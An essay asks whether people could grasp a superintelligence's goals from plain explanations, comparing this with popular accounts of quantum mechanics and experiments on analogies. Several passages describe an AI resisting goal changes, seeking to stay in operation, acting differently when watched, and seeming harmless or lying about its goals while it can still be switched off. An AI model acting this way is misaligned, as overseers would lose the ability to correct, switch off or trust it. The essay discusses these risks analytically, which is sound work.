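# Could people understand a superintelligence's goals from plain explanations and analogies?

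## What it would mean to understand a superintelligence's goals

A superintelligence is an AI system that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but it doesn't qualify either, because it isn't unified enough to count as one mind and nobody can have a conversation with it.

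If a superintelligence had goals, stating them exactly might take mathematics that most people can't read. They would have to rely on a popular explanation, one that uses ordinary words, analogies and examples, which might come from the system itself or from someone who had studied it. People who read popular physics books learn about quantum mechanics in roughly this way, and some of what they learn is false. Whether people could learn a superintelligence's goals this way depends a good deal on what counts as understanding a goal.

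The people who most need to understand a superintelligence's goals are those who must decide whether to trust it, correct it or switch it off. Trusting it requires some ability to predict what it will do. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation is no guide to its choice in a related one, however reasonable each choice looks. A record of good behaviour isn't enough evidence of good aims, because a capable system with bad aims may behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to study goals directly.

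The problem gets worse as an AI gains power. In *AI risk*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong imagined a spam filter that became intelligent. While it can only sort mail, its goal of reducing spam is harmless. With enough power, it could pursue the same goal by having all the spammers killed. Someone who had only watched it sort mail would have had no warning of this.

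### Goals, means and utility functions

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin and wants to save her life. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her life. English uses the same word, "want", for both kinds of goal, so a plain-language account of an agent's goals can easily confuse the two.

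A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues explain in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that an agent's preferences must meet two conditions for a utility function to represent them. They must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold, one can assign numbers so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Many sets of numbers work, since so far only their order matters.

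The sizes of the utilities matter when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. In Yudkowsky's example, the outcome "sister lives" has utility 1 and "sister dies" has utility 0. Her probability of living is 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which here is giving penicillin (0.9) rather than withholding it (0.3).

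Suppose two agents both prefer A to B and B to C. Both assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, but one assigns B 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.1. If each can choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so the first agent takes B and the second takes the toss. Someone who knew only the order of their preferences could not tell the two agents apart.

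### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of a simple goal in a powerful system is also Bostrom's, and it is deliberately silly. In the 2003 paper he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee goals that a person would find sensible. For example, an AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

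A commenter under Armstrong's post, christopherj, wrote that an AI's goals might be "completely specified in two words", such as "make paperclips". You can tell someone that goal without using mathematics. But christopherj doubted he could comprehend the AI's sub-goals and plans.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a short proof that nobody could. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. I̶t̶ 

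proves less than it seems to. It rules out a person who predicts every decision, but predicting some of them takes no such equality, and Yampolskiy himself allows that people could do better than chance. For detailed plans, though, his conclusion is hard to dispute. The developers of Deep Blue did not know what move it would make each turn.

They did know that it would try to win, which is why the paperclip example is less hopeless than it looks. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not guess Garry Kasparov's next chess move any better than a weaker grandmaster's. He could still predict that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster, because he knew Kasparov's goal and believed Kasparov could achieve it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where the car will end up, even if she can't predict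 any of the turns.

People could make some predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its terminal goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists instrumental goals that would serve almost any agent, including staying in operation, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources. Even a terminal goal that sounds modest can lead to these. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on gathering resources to keep checking that there really are 32. It would have no reason to stop as long as it had nothing better to do and the checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

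### Four grades of understanding

The agent with the 32 paperclips shows that someone can know the words for a goal and still be far from understanding it. It helps to distinguish four grades of understanding.

Repeating is the lowest level, where a person can say "it wants 32 paperclips" when asked. Recognising means sorting cases, such as saying whether the agent prefers a drawer with 32 paperclips or one with 30, and perhaps judging whether a bent wire too weak to hold paper counts as a paperclip. Predicting means getting the agent's choices right in cases the explanation didn't cover, such as what it does after finishing the last paperclip. Deriving means calculating those choices from the utility function and the probabilities, as in the penicillin sum.

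A popular explanation can't teach derivation, because it leaves out the necessary mathematics. Repetition is too little to aim for, since anyone could have repeated "reduce spam" without learning anything about the spammers. Popular explanation therefore aims at recognition and prediction. Prediction is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a system, but recognition is easily mistaken for it, because a reader who sorts every familiar case correctly will feel that she has understood.

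### The ranking test

In the comments under Armstrong's post, one user compared people facing an advanced AI to chimpanzees facing people, and doubted that any explanation could succeed. Another user, TheOtherDave, asked what a successful explanation would consist of and proposed a test. The AI explains its goals and then writes thousand-word descriptions of possible future worlds, and a person ranks the worlds in the order he thinks the AI would prefer. TheOtherDave expected to rank them significantly better after the explanation than before it.

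The test has two advantages. The person doesn't have to share the AI's vocabulary or follow its plans, because each description gives a finished outcome. The test also produces a numerical score. Five worlds make ten pairs, and the score is the number of pairs that the person puts in the same order as the AI. Ajayi and colleagues use the same kind of count to check rankings of seven statements, which make 21 pairs.

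Suppose a system explains that it wants people to live long lives free of disease, then describes five worlds. A reader who has thought about the explanation ranks the worlds as follows.

| World | System's order | Reader's order |
|---|---|---|
| People live to 150, in a medically supervised sleep from the age of 20 | 1 | 2 |
| People live to 120, awake and healthy | 2 | 1 |
| People live to 95, mostly healthy | 3 | 3 |
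| Lifespans and diseases stay as they are | 4 | 4 |
| A lasting epidemic halves the average lifespan | 5 | 5 |

Guessing would get about five pairs right on average, and this reader gets nine. Only five of the 120 possible orders of the five worlds score nine or better, so a guesser would do as well only once in 24 attempts. The reader has clearly learned something. She saw that a system that counts disease-free years would rank the sleeping world highly, but she assumed that being awake mattered too, which isn't part of the system's goal.

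If the system can bring about any of the five worlds, it will choose the one it ranks highest and put everyone to sleep. The reader judged nine of the ten pairs correctly but expected people to be awake, because the pair she got wrong was the system's top two worlds. If she had instead confused the two worst worlds, she would still have scored nine and would have predicted the system's choice. A reader who put the sleeping world first and the other four in exactly the reverse order would also have predicted it, despite scoring four, which is worse than guessing.

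Which pair of outcomes determines the system's behavior depends on what the system can do. A weak system that could only choose between better medicine and leaving things alone would act as the reader expects. As its power grows, it can bring about more of the worlds near the top of its ranking, and these may well be unlike anything the reader has experienced. The five outcomes on the list are also only a sample. Armstrong's post describes an AI whose goal is to increase human happiness as measured by surveys, and whose most efficient method is to publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy. A person could rank any number of ordinary social policies as that AI would and never think of the executions. A good ranking test would therefore include the outcomes the system ranks highest among all those it could reach, and would report which pairs the person got wrong as well as how many.

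It would also need a score from before the explanation, because people can do better than five out of ten without any explanation. A world in which somebody switched the system off early will rank low for most goals, and a system that learned from human writing may share some human tastes. Under TheOtherDave's wording, the explanation gets credit only for the improvement.

### Two assumptions

The test needs correct answers to score against, so it works only if the system has a goal, or at least a stable order of preference. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people's competing drives often leave them with no obvious top goal, though he thought a superintelligence might have a clearer structure. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking a reader gives can match more than two of these preferences.

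The available evidence comes from language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce it, such as Claude or GPT. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 of them pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world and asked which state they would prefer. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, the chance that three randomly picked states formed a circle like the one above fell below 1%.

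Ajayi and colleagues replied that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from the same collection and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. When each version is compared with the same outside statement, a coherent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this throughout 41.3% of the series, and 58.6% when it had time to reason first. The measure is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning, so the larger model was not more coherent here. Developers may deliberately close some of this gap. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes work that trains models directly for consistency, but notes that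 the characters models present still drift over long conversations.

A system may also rank outcomes consistently without having its preferred outcomes as goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So a person might learn to reproduce a model's stated ranking perfectly and still know little about what motivates it. This evidence covers one kind of behaviour in models weaker than today's best, and a superintelligence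 might be quite different, but it suggests scoring the ranking test against what a system does where possible.

The other assumption is that the system wants people to understand it. One participant in the 2014 thread said he was assuming this, and granted that an AI trying to be obscure would probably succeed. According to Armstrong's post, an AI might try because a system that people can still switch off benefits from seeming harmless, whatever its goals. In TheOtherDave's version of the test, the AI supplies the explanation, the worlds and the correct order, so if it lied consistently, the reader could still score ten out of ten.

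## What readers of popular books learn about quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the physics of very small things, such as electrons and photons, the particles of light. Its laws are mathematical, but most people who know something about them learned it from books, articles and talks that leave out the mathematics. These popular explanations are a useful comparison for explanations of a superintelligence's goals because physicists can already calculate the right answers, so we can check what the explanations lead people to expect.

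### A photon and two mirrors

A half-silvered mirror lets through half the light that reaches it and reflects the other half, but single photons don't split. If a lamp sends out one photon at a time and there is a detector on each side of the mirror, only one detector clicks for each photon. Over many photons, each detector clicks about half the time.

Suppose someone removes those detectors and uses ordinary mirrors to bring the two paths, an upper one and a lower one, back together at a second half-silvered mirror. Beyond it are two new detectors, A and B, and a photon can reach either of them by either path. If the paths have the right lengths, A clicks every time and B never does. The obvious guess, that the photon takes a random path at the first mirror and goes to a random detector at the second, would instead give it a (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2 chance of reaching A, and the same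 for B.

To get this answer, physicists give each route a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes are related to probabilities, but they can be negative. (In general they are complex numbers, but here we need only plus and minus signs.) Each half-silvered mirror multiplies a photon's amplitude by 1/√2, so a route that meets two of them has an amplitude of 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. Reflection from one face of the second mirror also reverses the sign, but of the four routes, this affects only the one that reaches B by the lower path.

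In *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1965) gave the rule for combining the routes of electrons passing through two holes: add the amplitudes for all the ways of reaching a detector, then square the total to get the probability.

- Detector A: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and 1² = 1, so it always fires.
- Detector B: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and 0² = 0, so it never fires.

Squaring first and then adding would give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for each detector, the same wrong answer that came from imagining that the photon picks a path. The correct calculation uses the same numbers but adds before squaring.

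Popular accounts often say that the photon takes both paths. This is an improvement because it suggests that both paths affect the result, but nobody could work out from it which detector fires. Suppose someone puts a piece of glass in the lower path, just thick enough to reverse the sign of the amplitude there. The sums become 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for A and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for B, so now only B fires. "It takes both paths" describes this arrangement as well as it describes the earlier one, where only A fired.

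More strangely, blocking the lower path makes detector B start to fire, though it never fired while both paths were open. Half the photons never arrive, and the rest have only one route to each detector, with an amplitude of 1/2 and so a probability of 1/4. Feynman described the same effect with electrons. Almost none reach certain places on the far screen when both holes are open, but plenty do when one hole is shut.

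| Arrangement | If the photon picked a path at random | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths open | A 50%, B 50% | A 100% |
| Glass in the lower path | A 50%, B 50% | B 100% |
| Lower path blocked | A 25%, B 25%, lost 50% | A 25%, B 25%, lost 50% |

Someone who believes that the photon takes only one path will get the last case right and may feel confirmed. Many physicists would accept the statement that the photon takes both paths, but a reader who has learned to repeat it still has to guess the result in all three cases.

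### "In two places at once"

The sentence "a particle can be in two places at once" describes a real feature of quantum mechanics. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, which gives an amplitude for each place where the particle might turn up. A wave function can have two separate peaks, which physicists call a superposition. But the sentence leads people to expect, wrongly, that they would find the particle in both places if they looked.

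In *Can a Quantum Particle Move in Two Directions at Once?*, the physicist Matt Strassler (2025) considered a single projectile whose wave function has one peak moving left and one moving right, with a ball on each side for it to hit. Four outcomes are conceivable: only the left ball moves, only the right ball moves, both move, or neither moves. When he solved the Schrödinger equation, which governs how wave functions change, the solution had only two peaks, one for the left ball moving alone and one for the right ball moving alone. No starting wave function for a single projectile can make it hit both balls.

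Strassler's correction is that superposition "is an OR, not an AND". This correctly describes what a measurement will find, and it removes the false prediction. But a reader who thinks it also describes what the particle was doing beforehand will again conclude that the photon takes one path or the other, and will predict the wrong result for the two mirrors. Strassler cautioned a reader that we can't necessarily learn from the wave function what a system did before the measurement. A fuller correction would be "but you will only ever find it in one place, and until you look, the two possibilities can cancel each other out."

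An argument under Strassler's post shows how someone can know a good deal about quantum mechanics and still have the wrong picture of it. One commenter, who had once written a program to simulate such collisions, proposed a case with two particles. The first is in a superposition of moving out from the centre to the left and to the right, and the second is in a superposition of coming in from the left and from the right. Strassler asked him, "as a test of your understanding", how likely the particles were to miss each other. The commenter thought they were certain to collide, since the parts meet on both sides at the same moment. Strassler answered that there are four equally likely combinations of directions. The particles meet head on in two of them and travel one behind the other in the other two, so the chance of a collision is 50%. The commenter eventually agreed, at least for collisions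 that someone then measures. The two men had been using the same words for some time before Strassler asked for a number and they found that they disagreed.

### "A quantum computer tries all answers at once"

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, and a qubit has one amplitude for being 0 and another for being 1. Writers often describe this as being "both 0 and 1 at the same time", and say that the machine gets its speed by trying every possible answer at once. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, has argued against this account for many years. His Quanta Magazine article *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021) calls it the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing on the subject.

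The sentence is right that a quantum computer can hold an amplitude for every possible answer, but reading the output gives only one answer. If the computer holds all 1,000 combinations of a lock in an equal superposition, reading the output gives one combination at random, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the lock. Aaronson points out that a person could pick a random answer without the computer.

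Readers who have been told only that a quantum computer tries every answer at once will expect it to quickly solve any problem with a huge number of candidate answers. Almost all experts believe that quantum computers won't quickly solve one such problem, the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. But Peter Shor showed in 1994 that they could quickly find the factors of large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. These readers would have no way to tell which of the two problems a quantum computer could solve quickly.

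Factoring is different because its mathematical structure lets the programmer make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of the right answer add up. The two mirrors do this on a tiny scale, with detector B as the wrong answer. The hard part is doing this without knowing in advance which answer is right. So the repair might read, "but you can read out only one of them, and it will be a random one unless the problem lets you make the wrong answers cancel."

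Aaronson made much the same correction in *THE TALK*, a comic he created with the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. According to Aaronson, Weinersmith came up with the premise, in which a mother gives her child an awkward talk about quantum computing instead of sex, and Aaronson drafted the dialogue. The mother explains that superposition means neither "and" nor "or". She says that events in quantum mechanics have amplitudes, which can cancel, and that this matters more than trying answers in parallel. Some readers complained that the comic's 62 panels were too many. The journalist Jacob Aron commented under Aaronson's post that "sometimes you just don't have room to be right".

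Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, since the correction above is one sentence long. But the correction makes a quantum computer sound less impressive, and it raises the question of how an answer can cancel, which is hard to answer unless the reader knows about amplitudes. Aaronson blames the money in the field for some of the bad accounts, but he thinks quantum computing would be hard to explain briefly and honestly without mathematics even if nobody had anything to sell. When the Quanta article came out, he noted in *More quantum computing popularization!* that journalists and investors were still getting the central points wrong after more than 25 years.

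### "Measuring one particle instantly affects the other"

Two particles are entangled when a single wave function describes both and the results of measuring them are linked, however far apart they are. For example, a physicist in Amsterdam and another in Tokyo could share many entangled pairs, prepared so that whenever one of them gets "up", the other gets "down". Once the Amsterdam physicist measures her particle, she knows what her colleague will find when he makes the same measurement on his. The popular description of entanglement conveys this well.

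It also wrongly suggests that she could send him a message faster than light. She can't control whether she gets "up" or "down". Her colleague sees a random run of results, half of each, and he would see the same if she had measured nothing. They can see the link only by comparing their lists, which requires a telephone or some other ordinary channel. A short addition prevents the mistake: "but nobody can choose the result, so nobody can use it to send a message."

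Entanglement can also be compared to a pair of gloves, with one posted to Amsterdam and the other to Tokyo. Whoever opens the first parcel learns at once which glove is in the second, but nobody imagines that this sends a signal. The comparison is right that entanglement can't be used to send messages, but it also suggests two other things about the particles. Each glove was left-handed or right-handed all along, and nothing that happens to one parcel affects the other. In the 1960s the physicist John Bell proposed measurements that could test whether both of these things are true of entangled particles. Experimenters have since carried out many versions, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) explains that the results show they cannot both be true. A reader who learns about entanglement from gloves will therefore be wrong about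 Bell's experiments, which very few readers will ever hear of.

Julia Cramer, a quantum physicist at Leiden University who also studies science communication, has used coins for the same purpose. In Leiden Science Magazine's *The art of explaining the unexplainable*, she recalls telling an audience of children that if she and a listener both flipped a coin, they would always get opposite sides. One child hadn't realised the coins were only a metaphor. Cramer found this out because she asks children to explain the idea back to her, which a writer can't do with readers.

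### What audiences take away

Several researchers have studied what popular accounts of quantum physics contain, and a few have tested what people learn from them. Aletta Meinsma and four colleagues analysed 501 TEDx talks that mentioned quantum science or technology in *Is everything quantum spooky and weird?* (2022). Among expert speakers, 70% explained at least one underlying idea, such as superposition or entanglement, compared with 28% of the others. About a quarter of the talks presented the subject as spooky or enigmatic. *Resource Letter QIE-1* (2026), an annotated list of research for physics teachers, adds that the talks discussed benefits much more than risks. Audiences therefore often hear that quantum physics is strange or useful without hearing how it works.

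The idea that quantum mechanics is spooky doesn't seem to spread very far. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) reports interviews with people in fields such as policy, ethics and the media who have a stake in quantum technology but aren't experts in it. "Spooky" or "enigmatic" descriptions came up 12 times, in only four of the interviews, and mostly in passing. One participant used the phrase "spooky nonsense".

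*Like a coin spinning in the air* (Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers first asked 22 specialists, nearly all of them scientists in quantum-related fields, to rate metaphors for accuracy and validity on a scale from 1 to 7. A coin spinning in the air scored highest for superposition, at 4.13, and a pair of dice scored highest for entanglement, at 5.30. Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone opens its box, scored 3.21. The specialists still said they would very probably use a metaphor when talking to non-experts, though one later emailed the researchers that using metaphors for something so profound was dangerous.

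The spinning coin, the metaphor that the specialists preferred, gives the wrong answer in the simplest experiment where superposition makes a difference, which uses two half-silvered mirrors. The coin is neither heads nor tails until it lands, which fits a photon that meets one half-silvered mirror and then a detector. But further tosses can't undo the first, so the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, whereas a photon that meets two half-silvered mirrors can be certain to reach A.

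In the main experiment, 1,167 people, representative of the Dutch population, read a short news article about a new quantum computer. Some articles included a paragraph of 73 to 80 words that explained superposition or entanglement with the coin or the dice. Others included a paragraph of similar length without a metaphor, and a control group got no explanation. The researchers then asked everyone how well they had understood the article, had them describe the phenomenon in their own words, and scored the descriptions from 0 to 4.

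| Group | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Actual understanding (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.58 | 0.19 |
| Explanation with a metaphor | 4.29 | 0.49 |
| Explanation without a metaphor | 4.26 | 0.62 |

Both kinds of explanation helped, but scores stayed very low. The difference between the two could have been due to chance, so the metaphors added no detectable benefit. Only 13.1% of the people who had read a metaphor used it in their answer. The readers who had learned least felt they understood the article best. Meinsma and colleagues suggest that the extra paragraph made the article seem harder, but acknowledge that they didn't give the control group an equally long text on something else. Experiments with other subjects have found that analogies make readers overconfident.

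For superposition, readers got one point each for mentioning the connection with quantum physics, writing that something can be A and B at the same time, writing that measurement has an influence, and adding that a single state is left afterwards. The last two points reward the repair to "in two places at once", so the scoring was fairly demanding about the effect of measurement. Because it didn't include cancellation, a reader could have scored four out of four without knowing which detector fires. A reader who wrote only that a particle is in two places at once would have earned a point. Of the four grades of understanding, the score measured something close to repetition. A study that asked readers to predict the result of an experiment the text hadn't described would be closer to the ranking test.

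### "Nobody understands quantum mechanics"

One possible response to how little a few dozen words teach is that nobody understands quantum mechanics anyway, as Feynman said in a lecture at Cornell University in 1964. He didn't believe newspaper claims that only twelve people had understood the theory of relativity, but he said he could safely say that nobody understood quantum mechanics. He was asking his listeners not to feel that they had to understand what followed "in terms of some model", and he warned them against asking themselves how nature could be like that, since nobody knew. In his later popular book *QED*, quoted in a collection at the University of St Andrews, he tells readers that his physics students don't understand it either, because he doesn't.

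Physicists could still predict what electrons would do. In the same lecture, Feynman gave the rule for adding amplitudes and squaring the total, and said that one could calculate the electrons' chances of arrival under any circumstances. But he thought no one had a picture of anything familiar that behaves the way electrons do.

Feynman explained the behavior of electrons with two pictures and said where each one fails. Bullets arrive whole, and the number that arrive with two holes open is the sum of the numbers for each hole alone. Water waves can arrive in any strength, and waves from two holes can cancel. Electrons arrive whole, like bullets, but their chances of arriving at different places follow the pattern of waves. Feynman called this "analogy and contrast" and said that pure analogy would fail. A listener who remembers both comparisons and their limits can work out that no electrons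 will arrive in some places, which can't be worked out from the comparison to a spinning coin.

Specialists still disagree about what the calculations describe. In 2025 the journal Nature surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, most of them physicists. Asked what the wave function is, 36% said that it represents something real, 47% that it is a useful tool, and 8% that it describes beliefs about the results of experiments. The most popular interpretation of quantum mechanics had 36% support, and only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. When asked whether measuring one entangled particle has a real and instant influence on the other, 39% said yes, and the rest disagreed or were unsure.

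The survey asked almost exactly whether "it takes both paths" is true. When asked if an unobserved electron passes through both slits in a screen, 31% of respondents said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless. Yet they all do the same calculations, and would agree on detector A if shown the two mirrors. A lay reader may know the claim that experts dispute without knowing how to do the calculation.

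In *Have You Given Your Kids “The Talk”?* (2016), a response to the comic, a physicist who blogs as 4gravitons wrote that mathematics is a collection of the ways people have found to state things precisely, and that there is no guarantee ordinary language can do the same job. A commenter objected that anyone can read a formula aloud. The physicist agreed, but replied that such a translation relies on the precision already built into the mathematics. He objected to people using looser language and expecting it to work just as well. The account of the two mirrors above also relies on mathematics. It is mostly in words, but without the fractions and the minus sign, readers couldn't use it to work out which detector fires.

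### From physics to goals

Each of the three popular sentences needed only a short addition, and the same may be true of explanations of goals. The reader who misjudged the sleeping world in the ranking test needed only to be told "it doesn't care whether people are awake." But somebody had to know to tell her that. Strassler knew that people expect both balls to move, and he could solve the equation that shows they don't. Someone explaining a superintelligence's goals would have to know what the system would choose and what the listener would wrongly expect. Even then, each addition corrects one mistake and gives little help in the next unfamiliar case.

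A superintelligence's goals could be easier to explain than quantum mechanics, because people have years of practice at working out what others want but no everyday experience with quantum amplitudes. That practice can also mislead them, because they fill gaps in an account of a goal with things a person would want.

Physicists can also correct bad analogies by experiment, a remedy that may not be available for goals. Anyone who thinks that a photon picks a path can send a million photons through two mirrors and count the clicks, and being wrong does little harm. Physicists can repeat the experiment with the glass in place or with one path blocked until only the right account fits the results. People can watch a superintelligence's small choices in a similar way, but they may get no second trial with its largest ones. A superintelligence may also act differently when it knows that someone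 is watching, and it might gain something by doing so. Checking which slit each electron goes through also changes the pattern on the screen, but that change follows a known rule.

People who popularise physics generally don't gain from being misunderstood, though there are exceptions. Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues observe in *Quantum Technologies and Society* (2021) that physicists embrace their subject's reputation for being incomprehensible to claim authority over it, and that promoters of quantum technology play up its weirdness to make it sound revolutionary. A company raising money may be happy for investors to believe that its machine tries every answer at once. But thousands of other people can do the calculation to check that claim, and some of them, like Aaronson, will spend years correcting the mistake in public. A superintelligence that explained its own goals might be the only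 one able to check the explanation, and it might well gain from being misunderstood.

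## Experiments on what analogies teach and where they mislead

Comparing entangled particles to a pair of gloves gives readers one right expectation and several wrong ones. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential theory of how people get expectations from an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), she proposed that an analogy carries relations from a familiar subject, the base, to an unfamiliar one, the target. A listener interprets her main example, "the hydrogen atom is like the solar system", roughly as follows.

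1. Match the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron.
2. Drop the attributes, which are properties of a single object. The sun is yellow and hot, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is.
3. Keep the relations, which hold between two or more objects. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. Among the relations, prefer those that form a connected system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass helps explain which of them orbits the other. The listener therefore carries over "more massive" and leaves "hotter" behind.

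These steps are the same whether the conclusions are true or false. About a century ago, physicists gave up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, but the analogy still conveys it. The listener has to check each conclusion against what she already knows about the target, and a listener who knows nothing else about atoms can't do this.

### Electricity as water and as a crowd

People who say that electricity "flows" might be reasoning from what they know about water or only borrowing the word. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested this by looking for mistakes that one analogy would produce and another wouldn't.

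In a simple circuit, a battery drives a current through a resistor, which limits the current. The current equals the voltage, or push, divided by the resistance. In the water analogy, the wire is a pipe, the battery is a raised reservoir and the resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd analogy, the wire is a corridor full of people pushing forward and the resistor is a gate. Both analogies teach the rule of thumb that flow increases with push and decreases with obstruction.

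The rule works until someone adds a second battery or resistor in parallel (side by side with the first). Currents in the table are relative to the current with one battery and one resistor, which is set to 1.

| Addition to the circuit | Actual current | Reasoning from water | Reasoning from a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series | 2 | More, since stacked reservoirs double the height of the water | More, since the crowd pushes harder |
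| Second battery in parallel | 1 | The same, since reservoirs side by side are no higher | No clear answer, so people may guess "more" |
| Second resistor in series | 1/2 | Less, since there are two narrow stretches | Less, since everyone must pass two gates |
| Second resistor in parallel | 2 | Often "less", since people count two obstructions | More, since two gates side by side let twice as many through |

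One interviewee got the last case wrong while thinking about pipes. When the interviewer suggested a crowd instead, the same person quickly worked out that two gates would let through twice as many people.

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students with little knowledge of physics compared the four circuits with the simple one, then reported how they had pictured electricity. Seven had pictured a fluid throughout and understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had pictured moving objects throughout. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors than on batteries. Gentner and Gentner report this pattern as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic was 4.53, just short of the threshold of about 4.67 for so few people.

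These students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the second experiment, the researchers taught 18 people one of three analogies each, using a one-page explanation. Seven learned about a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. In the mouse group, 93% of answers said the current with parallel resistors was equal to or greater than with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. This scoring was generous because it accepted "equal", which is wrong. When people marked the current on a scale, 71% of the mouse group's answers correctly showed an increase, compared with 50% for the pump and 40% for the reservoir, but these differences could be due to chance.

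The prediction about batteries failed. People who had learned about reservoirs should have seen that a second battery in parallel adds no voltage, but only 40% of their answers were correct, compared with 64% in the mouse group. When the researchers tested what the reservoir group knew about water, it got 35% right on questions about the flow from combined reservoirs, so these people didn't understand the relation they were supposed to apply to batteries.

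A correct analogy can still teach something false if the listener is wrong about the familiar thing it relies on. Water flows faster through two narrow pipes side by side than through one, so the water analogy leads anyone who knows this to the right answer about resistors in parallel. Similarly, if someone compares an AI system's goal to a doctor's, what the listener learns will depend on what she believes doctors want.

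### Several analogies that correct one another

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) found that many medical students' understanding of a concept had been reduced to the analogy that introduced it, even though they go on to learn the full account. For example, teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing. The students know that vessels stretch and pipes don't, but they tend to treat everything that opposes blood flow as the kind of resistance a narrow pipe would cause. They therefore think a vessel's stretchiness matters only because it changes the vessel's width. In fact, the stretching and the repeated acceleration of the blood also oppose its flow, in ways that differ from this resistance.

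Students also compare a failing heart to an overstretched balloon, since both are large and weak. Stretching weakens the balloon, and students assume it weakens the heart too. According to Spiro and colleagues, the heart instead weakens because the processes that activate its muscle fail, and it grows larger as a result.

The short corrections to popular statements about quantum mechanics say where an analogy fails. Spiro and colleagues thought such warnings weren't enough because, in their experience, students heard them but over time remembered only the analogy. They proposed adding a second analogy that is strong where the first is weak, then a third, and so on. Their main example is a muscle fibre, which contracts because many tiny arms inside it pull on neighbouring filaments.

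- A rowing crew shows many small arms producing force together. But it suggests that the whole fibre travels in one direction, so the next picture has two crews facing each other and pulling towards the middle.
- Oars slip through water, whereas the arms grip something and pull it. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows the pulling and also that the fibre can shorten only so far.
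- A woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls on it, shows that there is a limit to how far the fibre can lengthen.
- Rowers normally pull in time, but the arms don't. A galley where someone calls out which rowers should pull corrects this.

The student keeps all of these pictures and learns which to use for which question. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Spiro and colleagues had used it only informally and had not completed a formal experiment. They found the misconceptions through open-ended discussions with students, and they don't report how many students held each one.

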